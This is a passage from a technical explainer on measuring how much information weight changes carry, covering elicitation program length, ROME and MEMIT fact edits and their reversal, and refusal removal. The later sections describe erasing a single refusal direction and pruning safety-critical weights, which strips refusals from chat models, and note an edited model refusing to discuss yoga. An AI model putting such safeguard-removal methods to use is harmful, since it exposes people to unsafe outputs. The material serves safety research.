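bits, where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model finds predictable is therefore cheap to include.

Another kind of program stores compressed training examples. It decodes them one batch at a time, trains the model on each batch, and then answers the test questions with the trained model. This training can change billions of weights, but the program contains only the examples and the instructions for using them.

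The remaining programs store the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. These weights often take more bits than the data used to train them. Compressing a fine-tuning update to one bit per parameter has the same problem. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the compressed update takes about 3 billion bits, while the largest dataset in the study takes about 30 million.

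### How short the programs are

Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "use only lowercase", all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits.

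Most of the 4,358 bits are probably ordinary code. The scripts for the methods that could produce such a short program take 2,832 to 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 to 1,526 bits for the prompt or training examples. That is at most 191 bytes, far too little to teach a model arithmetic. As with the tiny adapters, much of the improvement may come from getting the model to answer in the expected way.

Such small totals also depend on the programming language. Switching to another language changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That could easily double the length of a 4,000-bit program but would hardly affect one of a million bits.

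Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, training only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues had done, produced longer programs and lower scores than the best alternatives. A model can therefore fail the output-layer test for a capability that a short program can bring out.

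The results are also consistent with the objection by Raghavendra and colleagues. Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits, and much longer programs did not improve it much further. A few hundred bytes may be enough for a good score, but the last few points need far more information. The hypothesis is most convincing when it includes a target score, which the original version did not.

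### What pre-training and post-training contribute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the program. After pre-training, its best score was 67.6%, which took 5 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Its best score on IFEval took about 3 megabytes. Pre-trained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%.

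The last figure is a very loose upper bound on how much information the task requires. Fifty billion bits is the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program must have stored the entire fine-tuned model. But that model was trained on the dataset that takes up about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The megabyte figures are more informative, though they are also only upper bounds.

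After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made little difference to scores. Scores were also higher, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3, however, had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate this explanation from the rest of the effect. More generally, post-training moves information from the program into the weights, where it no longer counts towards the program's length. A program that starts from the finished SmolLM3 assistant benefits from post-training on 37.5 billion distinct tokens,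 about 150 gigabytes of text.

The 13-parameter result has the same advantage, because Morris and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Adapting the pre-trained version would probably take more bits.

### Thirteen numbers and 24 million positions

The thirteen coefficients take 208 bits. Compare this with zeroing an arbitrary 0.5% of the weights in a model with 8 billion. No new values are necessary, but the message has to say which 40 million weights to zero. If $N$ is the number of weights and $q$ is the fraction chosen, the number of possible selections is about $2^{NH(q)}$, where

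$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For $q=0.005$, $H(q)$ is about 0.0454, so specifying the selection takes about 363 million bits, or 45 megabytes. Most selections have no shorter description, because there are too few shorter messages to cover them all. The coding region in Llama-3.1-8B is somewhat smaller, with 23.7 million of about 7 billion weights. Listing those weights would take roughly 230 million bits, about a million times as many as the thirteen numbers take.

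But Kum and colleagues found the coding region by running a short scoring formula on two public collections of text, so anyone who has the model and those texts can run the same formula and get the same list. The script would probably be about as long as the training scripts in the task-complexity experiments, which take a few thousand bits. If the texts aren't available, the message has to include them too, which makes it longer. A program might avoid this by having the model write its own sample texts, but Kum and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting region would work.

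The 208 bits don't include the script that applies the coefficients. TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices add few bits, because the script can regenerate them from a short starting number, called a seed. But the LoRA script in the task-complexity experiments takes 8,376 bits, and a TinyLoRA script would probably be about as long.

| Change | What a direct description lists | Direct description | Shorter alternative |
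|---|---|---|---|
| 13 trained coefficients | 13 values | 208 bits, plus a script | None known |
| Zeroing an arbitrary 0.5% of 8 billion weights | 40 million positions | 363 million bits | Usually none |
| Zeroing the coding region in Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 million positions | About 230 million bits | A scoring script, plus the texts if they aren't available |
| Rank-one LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 million values | 40 million bits, plus a script | A training script and the data |

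If we count the information in the scripts but not in the texts, removing coding ability and training thirteen coefficients may both take around ten thousand bits. The large difference in parameter counts mostly reflects how the researchers chose to describe each change. Training adjusted only thirteen parameters, but that doesn't necessarily make the change exceptionally small. Nor does removing coding ability necessarily take a lot of information, even though the change is described as a list of 24 million weights.

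The number format also matters. When Morris and colleagues kept updates to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under a kilobyte, 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even though only half as many fit in the same space.

Low conditional complexity is also limited as evidence, because it can't prove that an ability was in the weights from the start. Program length doesn't measure the effort of finding the program or the time it takes to run. A hundred-byte prompt counts the same whether someone wrote it in a minute or tested a million alternatives. A short script could have a model invent problems, check its own answers and train on them for months, and the model might learn a great deal in that time.

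### Measuring what a training run adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on a particular training run. Imagine that Alice has questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and they start with identical models. Alice uses the current model's predictions to compress each answer and sends it to Bob, and both then train on it in exactly the same way. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent any weights.

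The measure, excess description length (EDL), is the total length of Alice's messages minus what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_\text{test}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the number of bits it takes to send answer $y_i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_\text{test}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits per new answer under the final model. If the answers are 1,000 coin flips, Alice sends about 1,000 bits, but each new flip still takes one bit under the final model, so the EDL is about zero. If the answers follow a simple rule, Alice might send 60 bits before the model has learned it. After that, new answers take almost no bits, so the EDL is about 60 bits.

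Unlike task complexity, EDL can be calculated from training logs and a test set. It measures how much useful information one method extracted from one dataset, which may be far more than the shortest program would need. Donoway and colleagues want to use it to distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one, since a model may score the same before training in both cases. Their paper develops the theory with toy models, so it doesn't show how well this works for large language models.

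### Releasing open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can adapt the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ to assess the risk. If $T$ is a dangerous task, releasing a model that contains little information about it doesn't make the task much easier. But if the model contains a lot, someone who downloads it may need only a short program to obtain the capability.

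$I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the length of the shortest program that works without any model, and nobody has a good way to estimate that length. Researchers can at best find upper bounds for both complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds could be too high or too low. For a new release, it would also be more useful to know how much the model adds to those already public. These programs could download public datasets too, so only the bits that someone can't easily get elsewhere matter.

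Conditional complexity is easier to use as a warning than as evidence of safety. If testers find a short program that brings out a dangerous capability, they have shown that doing so takes little extra information, although running the program might still take a lot of computing. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a shorter program may exist and a latent capability can look exactly like a missing one.

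## What does a rank-one edit do to a stored fact?

A rank-one edit can change a single fact in a language model by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector to one weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 8,000 numbers are enough to describe such an edit. The edited model gives the new answer even when the question is rephrased. But researchers have since found several ways to bring back the old answer for most facts, so these edits seem to suppress the old fact more than erase it.

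### A layer as a store of keys and values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL looks up the object, they added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored one activation at a time. Apart from activations just before the answer, restoring those at the last token of the subject's name helped most, and this effect depended on the MLPs in the middle layers. Researchers dispute whether this test finds the best place to edit.

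An MLP has two matrices. The first expands the incoming activations into a longer list of numbers. After a nonlinear step, the second turns that list into the layer's output. ROME edits only the second matrix, $W$, and treats it as a memory. The matrix's input $k$ is a key that represents the subject, and its output $v=Wk$ is a value that represents the information retrieved about that subject. ROME assumes that $W$ minimises the total squared error $\|WK-V\|_F^2$, where the columns of $K$ are all the keys from training and the columns of $V$ are their values.

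To get the key $k_*$ for a subject, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the input vectors to $W$ at the last token of the name. With the weights held fixed, it then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that, when substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. Another term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

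The last step looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the old memories as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat WK-V\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a column of multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, gives $\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$. The original matrix satisfies $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves

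$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The column $\Lambda$ points from the old value to the new one, and the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines which inputs the edit affects. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the overlap $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so the edit barely affects a subject whose key has little overlap. The keys from training are not available, but the formula needs only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

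### A two-by-two example

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and the layer has stored the key $(1,0)$ three times and the key $(0,1)$ once. Then $C$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want to change the output for the key $k_*=(1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $v_*=(1,5)$.

The gap $v_*-Wk_*$ is $(0,4)$. Multiplying the key by $C^{-1}$ gives $(1/3,1)$, whose overlap with $k_*$ is $4/3$, so $\Lambda=(0,4)\div 4/3=(0,3)$. The edited matrix is

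$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and it does turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,5)$.

The edit also changes the outputs for the stored keys. The input $(1,0)$ now gives $(1,1)$, which is off by 1, and $(0,1)$ gives $(0,4)$, which is off by 3. Over the four stored keys, the squared error is $3\times1^2+3^2=12$. Splitting the change evenly between the two columns would also have produced $(1,5)$, but with an error of $3\times2^2+2^2=16$. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the error by putting most of the change in the direction that the stored keys use less. A real layer has thousands of directions, so an edit can usually change the outputs for other keys much less than this.

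In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. One edit can change all 10,240,000 entries, about 0.7% of the model's weights, but the column and row that define it hold only 8,000 numbers. Gradient descent trains only the 1,600 numbers in $v_*$, because the row is computed from the subject's name and the text statistics. At 16 bits per number, the column and row take 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. A program that stored the new sentence and repeated the procedure could take even less space.

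### The original results and their limits

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for this purpose. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. They also checked neighbours, other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre when an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. The table gives results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

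| Method | New answer preferred | Same, with rephrased prompts | Neighbours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was unusual in 2022 because it did well both at carrying an edit over to rephrased prompts and at leaving similar subjects unchanged. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Human raters found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact than text from models edited with limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

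These tests missed some of the damage. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that a ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. That average can't include the worst cases, since one edit raised perplexity to about 22 million. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose far less, from 9.46 to 9.59.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying memory and listed several limits. It changes one fact at a time, in one direction only. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark, which takes another edit. They had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warned that an edited model generates made-up but plausible details to go with the new fact.

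### Editing thousands of facts with MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, drops the requirement that each new key return exactly its new value. It minimises the combined error on old and new memories, which gives the update

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ holds the gaps between the desired and current values, and $C_0$ is the matrix $C$ for the old keys, multiplied by a weight that controls how strongly the update protects them. The rank of $\Delta$ can be as high as the number of edited facts, up to the width of the layer. Editing 10,000 facts in a layer 4,096 wide can therefore produce a full-rank update.

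MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it finds an activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap to that target, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way until layer 8 closes the rest.

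After 10,000 MEMIT edits made at once, GPT-J gave the desired answer to 96.7% of the questions, up from 26.4%, while its accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, it gave the desired answer to 21.0% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. But MEMIT also causes damage when many edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J this way. Performance declined gradually for much longer than with ROME, and single edits were less likely to disable the model.

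### One mask that reverses many edits

ROME adds a rank-one matrix to $W$, so anyone who has the original weights can subtract the edit exactly. It is harder to tell whether the old fact can still be recovered from the edited model alone. Holmov and colleagues tested this by multiplying the edited matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros. Each zero removes the whole weight, including its original value.

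They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the new one and to keep the model's output close to that of the unedited model, with a penalty for removing more than 10% of the weights. They tested the mask on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained a mask for one of the edited layers on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another batch of 1,000. The table gives results for the unseen edits.

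| Editor and model | Share of one layer zeroed | Original answer preferred | Same top answer as the original model | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
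| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually under 2%. MEMIT edited five layers of GPT-2 XL, so the 4.5% of one layer is 0.9% of the edited weights.

In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask removes about a million weights. Specifying that many arbitrary positions among 10.24 million takes about 4.8 million bits, nearly 40 times as many as specifying a single edit. By this measure, reversing one edit with a mask takes a larger change than making it, but the same mask works on thousands of edits.

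A mask with this much freedom could have learned to favour common answers, because the training and test edits involved the same ten relations. Holmov and colleagues tested this by trying the ROME masks on ten other relations. The masks restored the original answer in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama, so favouring common answers can't explain most of the effect, though it may explain some of it in Llama. The choice of weights also mattered. Zeroing the weights that the edit had changed most restored over 90% of the original answers only when it covered about 30% of the layer, and removing whole rows or columns required nearly the entire layer. A random mask of the same size would be a cleaner control.

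### The role of attention

Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit works by producing an unusually strong signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the answer's score as it did in the original model. Attention in later layers then passed on so much of this signal that it outweighed the original answer. The later MLPs contributed to the original answer much as before. Applying the mask removed the excess attention and hardly changed the MLP contributions.

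The evidence is clearer for GPT-2 XL than for Llama. Editing raised the average probability of the new answer from 4.5% to 87% in GPT-2 XL, but only from 0.002% to 0.02% in Llama-3.2-3B. A successful edit should make the new answer likely, so the Llama figures may be for the wrong token, such as the word without its leading space.

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits depend on the weights that the mask removes by keeping the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these weights are necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The mask also interferes with ROME's formula, which assumes that every entry of the matrix can change. If a tenth of the entries stay at zero, the layer will generally not return $v_*$ for the subject's key. Repeating the test with a different mask of the same size would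 show how much of the drop comes from this interference.

They also argue that suppression explains why edits don't spread to related facts. For example, a model edited to name Lyon as the capital of France may still answer other questions as if the capital were Paris. But ROME optimises only the answer to one question about one subject, so it could fail to update related facts even if it had erased the old answer completely.

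### Removing the strongest components

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed ROME edits without training or any information about the edited fact. They used the singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into column-times-row products, then removed the strongest few. This works if the edit is strong enough to dominate those products. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest product was almost parallel to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several products.

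The table gives results for 310 edits. A reversal counts as correct if the model's next token matches the original model's.

| Model | Correct after dropping one product | Best result | Products dropped for best result | New answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% | 10 | 27% |

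The best results are slightly optimistic, because Youssef and colleagues chose the number of products to remove using the same edits they tested on. But the test was strict in requiring an exact match. When the original model continued a sentence about David Beckham with "soccer player" and the repaired one wrote "footballer", this counted as a failure. On six language tests, Llama-3-8B did about as well after the reversal as before it. The procedure takes very little information to describe, since anyone with the edited matrix can compute the products and needs to know only how many to remove.

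Dropping whole products also undoes edits that someone may want to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited 100 facts and then tried to reverse 50 of them using only the edited model and the list of facts to reverse. Their method trains a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each entry of the strongest columns and rows, so it can shrink part of a product. After they reversed ROME edits in GPT-2 XL this way, 96% of the selected facts matched the original model, up from 21% before, and 74% of the other 50 still matched the edited model. Dropping the products left only 21% of the other 50 intact.

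MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B were harder to separate. After reversal, 59% of the selected facts matched the original model and 55% of the others survived. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an edit is harder to isolate when it is spread over several layers. A simpler approach, editing the selected answers back with AlphaEdit, reversed just as many of the selected facts and preserved 77% of the others. AlphaEdit is a relative of MEMIT designed to protect other knowledge.

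### Recovering old answers without changing the weights

All these methods alter the edited weights, so they don't show whether the edited model can produce the old answers without further changes to its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* with MEMENTO, which puts 16 trained vectors in front of the question. For GPT-2 XL, these vectors contain 25,600 trained numbers, all outside the model. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others.

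With the vectors in place, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's for 80% of the unseen facts, averaged over three models and five editors, with a range of 72% to 86%. Vectors trained on one editor's edits also worked on the others'. A sequence of 16 ordinary text tokens, which a user could type, recovered 49%.

The vectors can't contain the answers to questions that played no part in their training, so apart from lucky guesses at common answers, the correct answers must come from the edited model's weights. This is the most direct evidence that the edits suppress facts without erasing them. But the vectors do more than cancel edits, since they also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 36% to 55%, perhaps partly by getting the models to state an answer directly.

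The key-value picture partly explains how the old answers return. An edit adds $\Delta Wk$ to a layer's output, so its effect depends on the key $k$ at the subject's name. The vectors change the activations there, and hence the key. In models edited with MEMIT, this shrank the edit's contribution by 64–87%. But the contribution shrank about as much for facts the vectors failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't always enough to bring back the old answer.

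Baser and colleagues did not test ROME, and the five editors they tested (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME) all compute keys and values in the same way. The evidence for suppression in ROME therefore comes from the experiments that changed the weights. All four studies used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and mostly replaced true facts with false ones, one short answer at a time. Youssef and colleagues also report reversing edits from MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the weight changes, but Holmov and colleagues did not test whether such edits rely on attention in the same way. In most tests, some original answers did not return. Those facts may be gone, or the method may be unable to recover them.

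## Why can one direction switch off refusal?

A chat model can refuse thousands of different requests on many subjects. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that erasing one direction from a model's activations stops most of its refusals and leaves its other abilities nearly intact. The same change can be made to the weights. In a model with eight billion parameters, it alters about 2.9 billion weights, but the direction's 4,096 components are enough to describe it.

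### The difference between two averages

Researchers call the running total that passes between transformer layers the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, the stream at each position in the text is a column $x$ of 4,096 numbers. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the stream's activations over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length one:

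$$r=\text{mean}(x_\text{harmful})-\text{mean}(x_\text{harmless}),\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one request, such as its topic, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. The difference varies from one part of the network to another, so the researchers computed many candidate directions and kept the most effective one for each model.

The number $\hat r^\top x$ measures how far an activation points along the direction. Erasing the direction means subtracting that part from every activation:

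$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

A matrix $W$ that writes to the stream adds $Wt$ to it, where $t$ is the matrix's input. Removing the part of $Wt$ along $\hat r$ has the same effect as replacing the matrix with

$$W'=W-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top W).$$

The subtracted term is the column $\hat r$ times the row $\hat r^\top W$, so this is a rank-one change. The stream is the sum of what each matrix writes to it, so if none of those outputs has a component along $\hat r$, the total doesn't either. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream is therefore mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction from every activation.

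### Counting the change

In Llama-3-8B, 65 matrices write to the residual stream: the embedding matrix, which maps each token to a vector, and two matrices in each of the 32 layers.

| Matrix | Number | Size of each | Entries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525,336,576 |
| Attention output | 32 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 536,870,912 |
| MLP output | 32 | 4,096 × 14,336 | 1,879,048,192 |
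| All | 65 | | 2,941,255,680 |

The edit can change all of these entries, which make up 37% of the model's weights. An arbitrary rank-one change to each of the 65 matrices would take about 984,000 numbers to describe. But this edit uses the same column for every matrix, and anyone with the original weights can calculate the rows, so the 4,096 numbers in $\hat r$ are enough to describe it. At 16 bits each, they take up 8 kilobytes. No parameters are trained, because the direction comes from averaging rather than gradient descent.

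The edit also moves the weights only a short distance. If a matrix were equally strong in all 4,096 output directions, removing one direction would change the matrix by 1/64 of its Frobenius norm, or about 1.6%.

### Effects on refusal and other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave answers that a separate classifier rated unsafe. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. In these tests, the direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal.

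The edit didn't remove every mechanism for refusal. In a test with 159 other requests, the edited Llama-2-7B gave a harmful answer to 79.9% of them, but to only 22.6% when the model's standard safety instructions came first. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Edited Qwen models scored about the same with and without their standard instructions, which contain little about safety. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, and suggest that the two families respond differently to such instructions.

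The table shows test scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
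| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. But part of the loss comes from the direction they used. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a direction by gradient descent to control refusal while leaving responses to harmless requests unchanged. Across seven models, erasing the difference of averages lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the trained direction.

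Some side effects depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models could still judge right from wrong without the refusal direction. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero and accuracy on moral judgments hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, that accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, whereas erasing random directions left it at about 75%.

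To explain the difference between OLMo and Llama, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched pairs of requests, limiting the swap to the part that encodes moral content. In Llama, this reproduced 85% of a full swap's effect on refusal and 79% of its effect on moral judgment. In OLMo, the figures were 24% and 66%. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama it draws on much of what the model uses for moral judgment and is harder to remove cleanly. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero.

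### Safety-critical weights and ranks

Other researchers have deleted weights to measure how many of them refusal depends on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave each weight in Llama-2-chat two importance scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for following ordinary instructions. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. They then deleted only the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. With less than 3% of the weights gone, the 7B model refused almost nothing, and its accuracy stayed above 50%.

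That is still a loss of up to eight points, so the 3% figure depends on how much damage one accepts. The test also counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so gibberish would count too.

Wei and colleagues also looked for directions in each matrix's output. Let $\Pi^s$ project onto the directions most important for refusals and $\Pi^u$ onto those most important for ordinary responses. They replaced each matrix with

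$$W'=W-(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W,$$

which removes the refusal directions except for the parts that ordinary responses need. The abstract reports that the critical directions make up about 2.5% of the total, or roughly 100 of 4,096 per matrix. In one of their examples, though, removing only the top six stopped 71% of refusals in ordinary use and left general accuracy at 58%.

The edit by Arditi and colleagues has the same form as this one, with $\hat r\hat r^\top$ in place of $(I-\Pi^u)\Pi^s$. But Wei and colleagues searched for separate directions in every matrix, while Arditi and colleagues use a single direction in the residual stream for all the matrices that write to it. The size of an edit depends heavily on how it is described. Listing an arbitrary 3% of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in Llama-2-7B's layers takes about 1.3 billion bits, while writing down one direction in the same model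 takes 65,536 bits.

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, later found a smaller set of weights. They modified 0.19% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, about a sixteenth of the earlier 3%. General accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.6%, and the success rate of harmful requests in a basic test reached 53%. The effect on refusal was weaker than with the 3% region.

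The location of such a region depends partly on the data used to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search by Wei and colleagues with ten sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. The result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across models and settings, and from 0.15 to 0.37 after they removed weights needed for ordinary instructions. This measure is strict, because a weight missing from even one region doesn't count as shared. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share practically nothing, so the regions have a common core.

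### Freezing the critical weights

If refusal depended entirely on a small set of weights, freezing those weights might protect it during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuning the rest on a few ordinary, harmless instructions. Other researchers had already found that fine-tuning on such instructions weakened refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

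| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little fine-tuning. With 100 examples, freezing even two-thirds of the weights made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism.

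The result is less surprising given how few weights training needs to change. Adewuyi and colleagues matched full RL training in small models by training only random 1% subsets of the weights, and here at least a third of the weights were free to change. Freezing a weight also doesn't keep its effect constant, because earlier layers can change the input it multiplies. A weight can therefore be necessary for refusal in the original model even if freezing it gives no control over what the model learns next.

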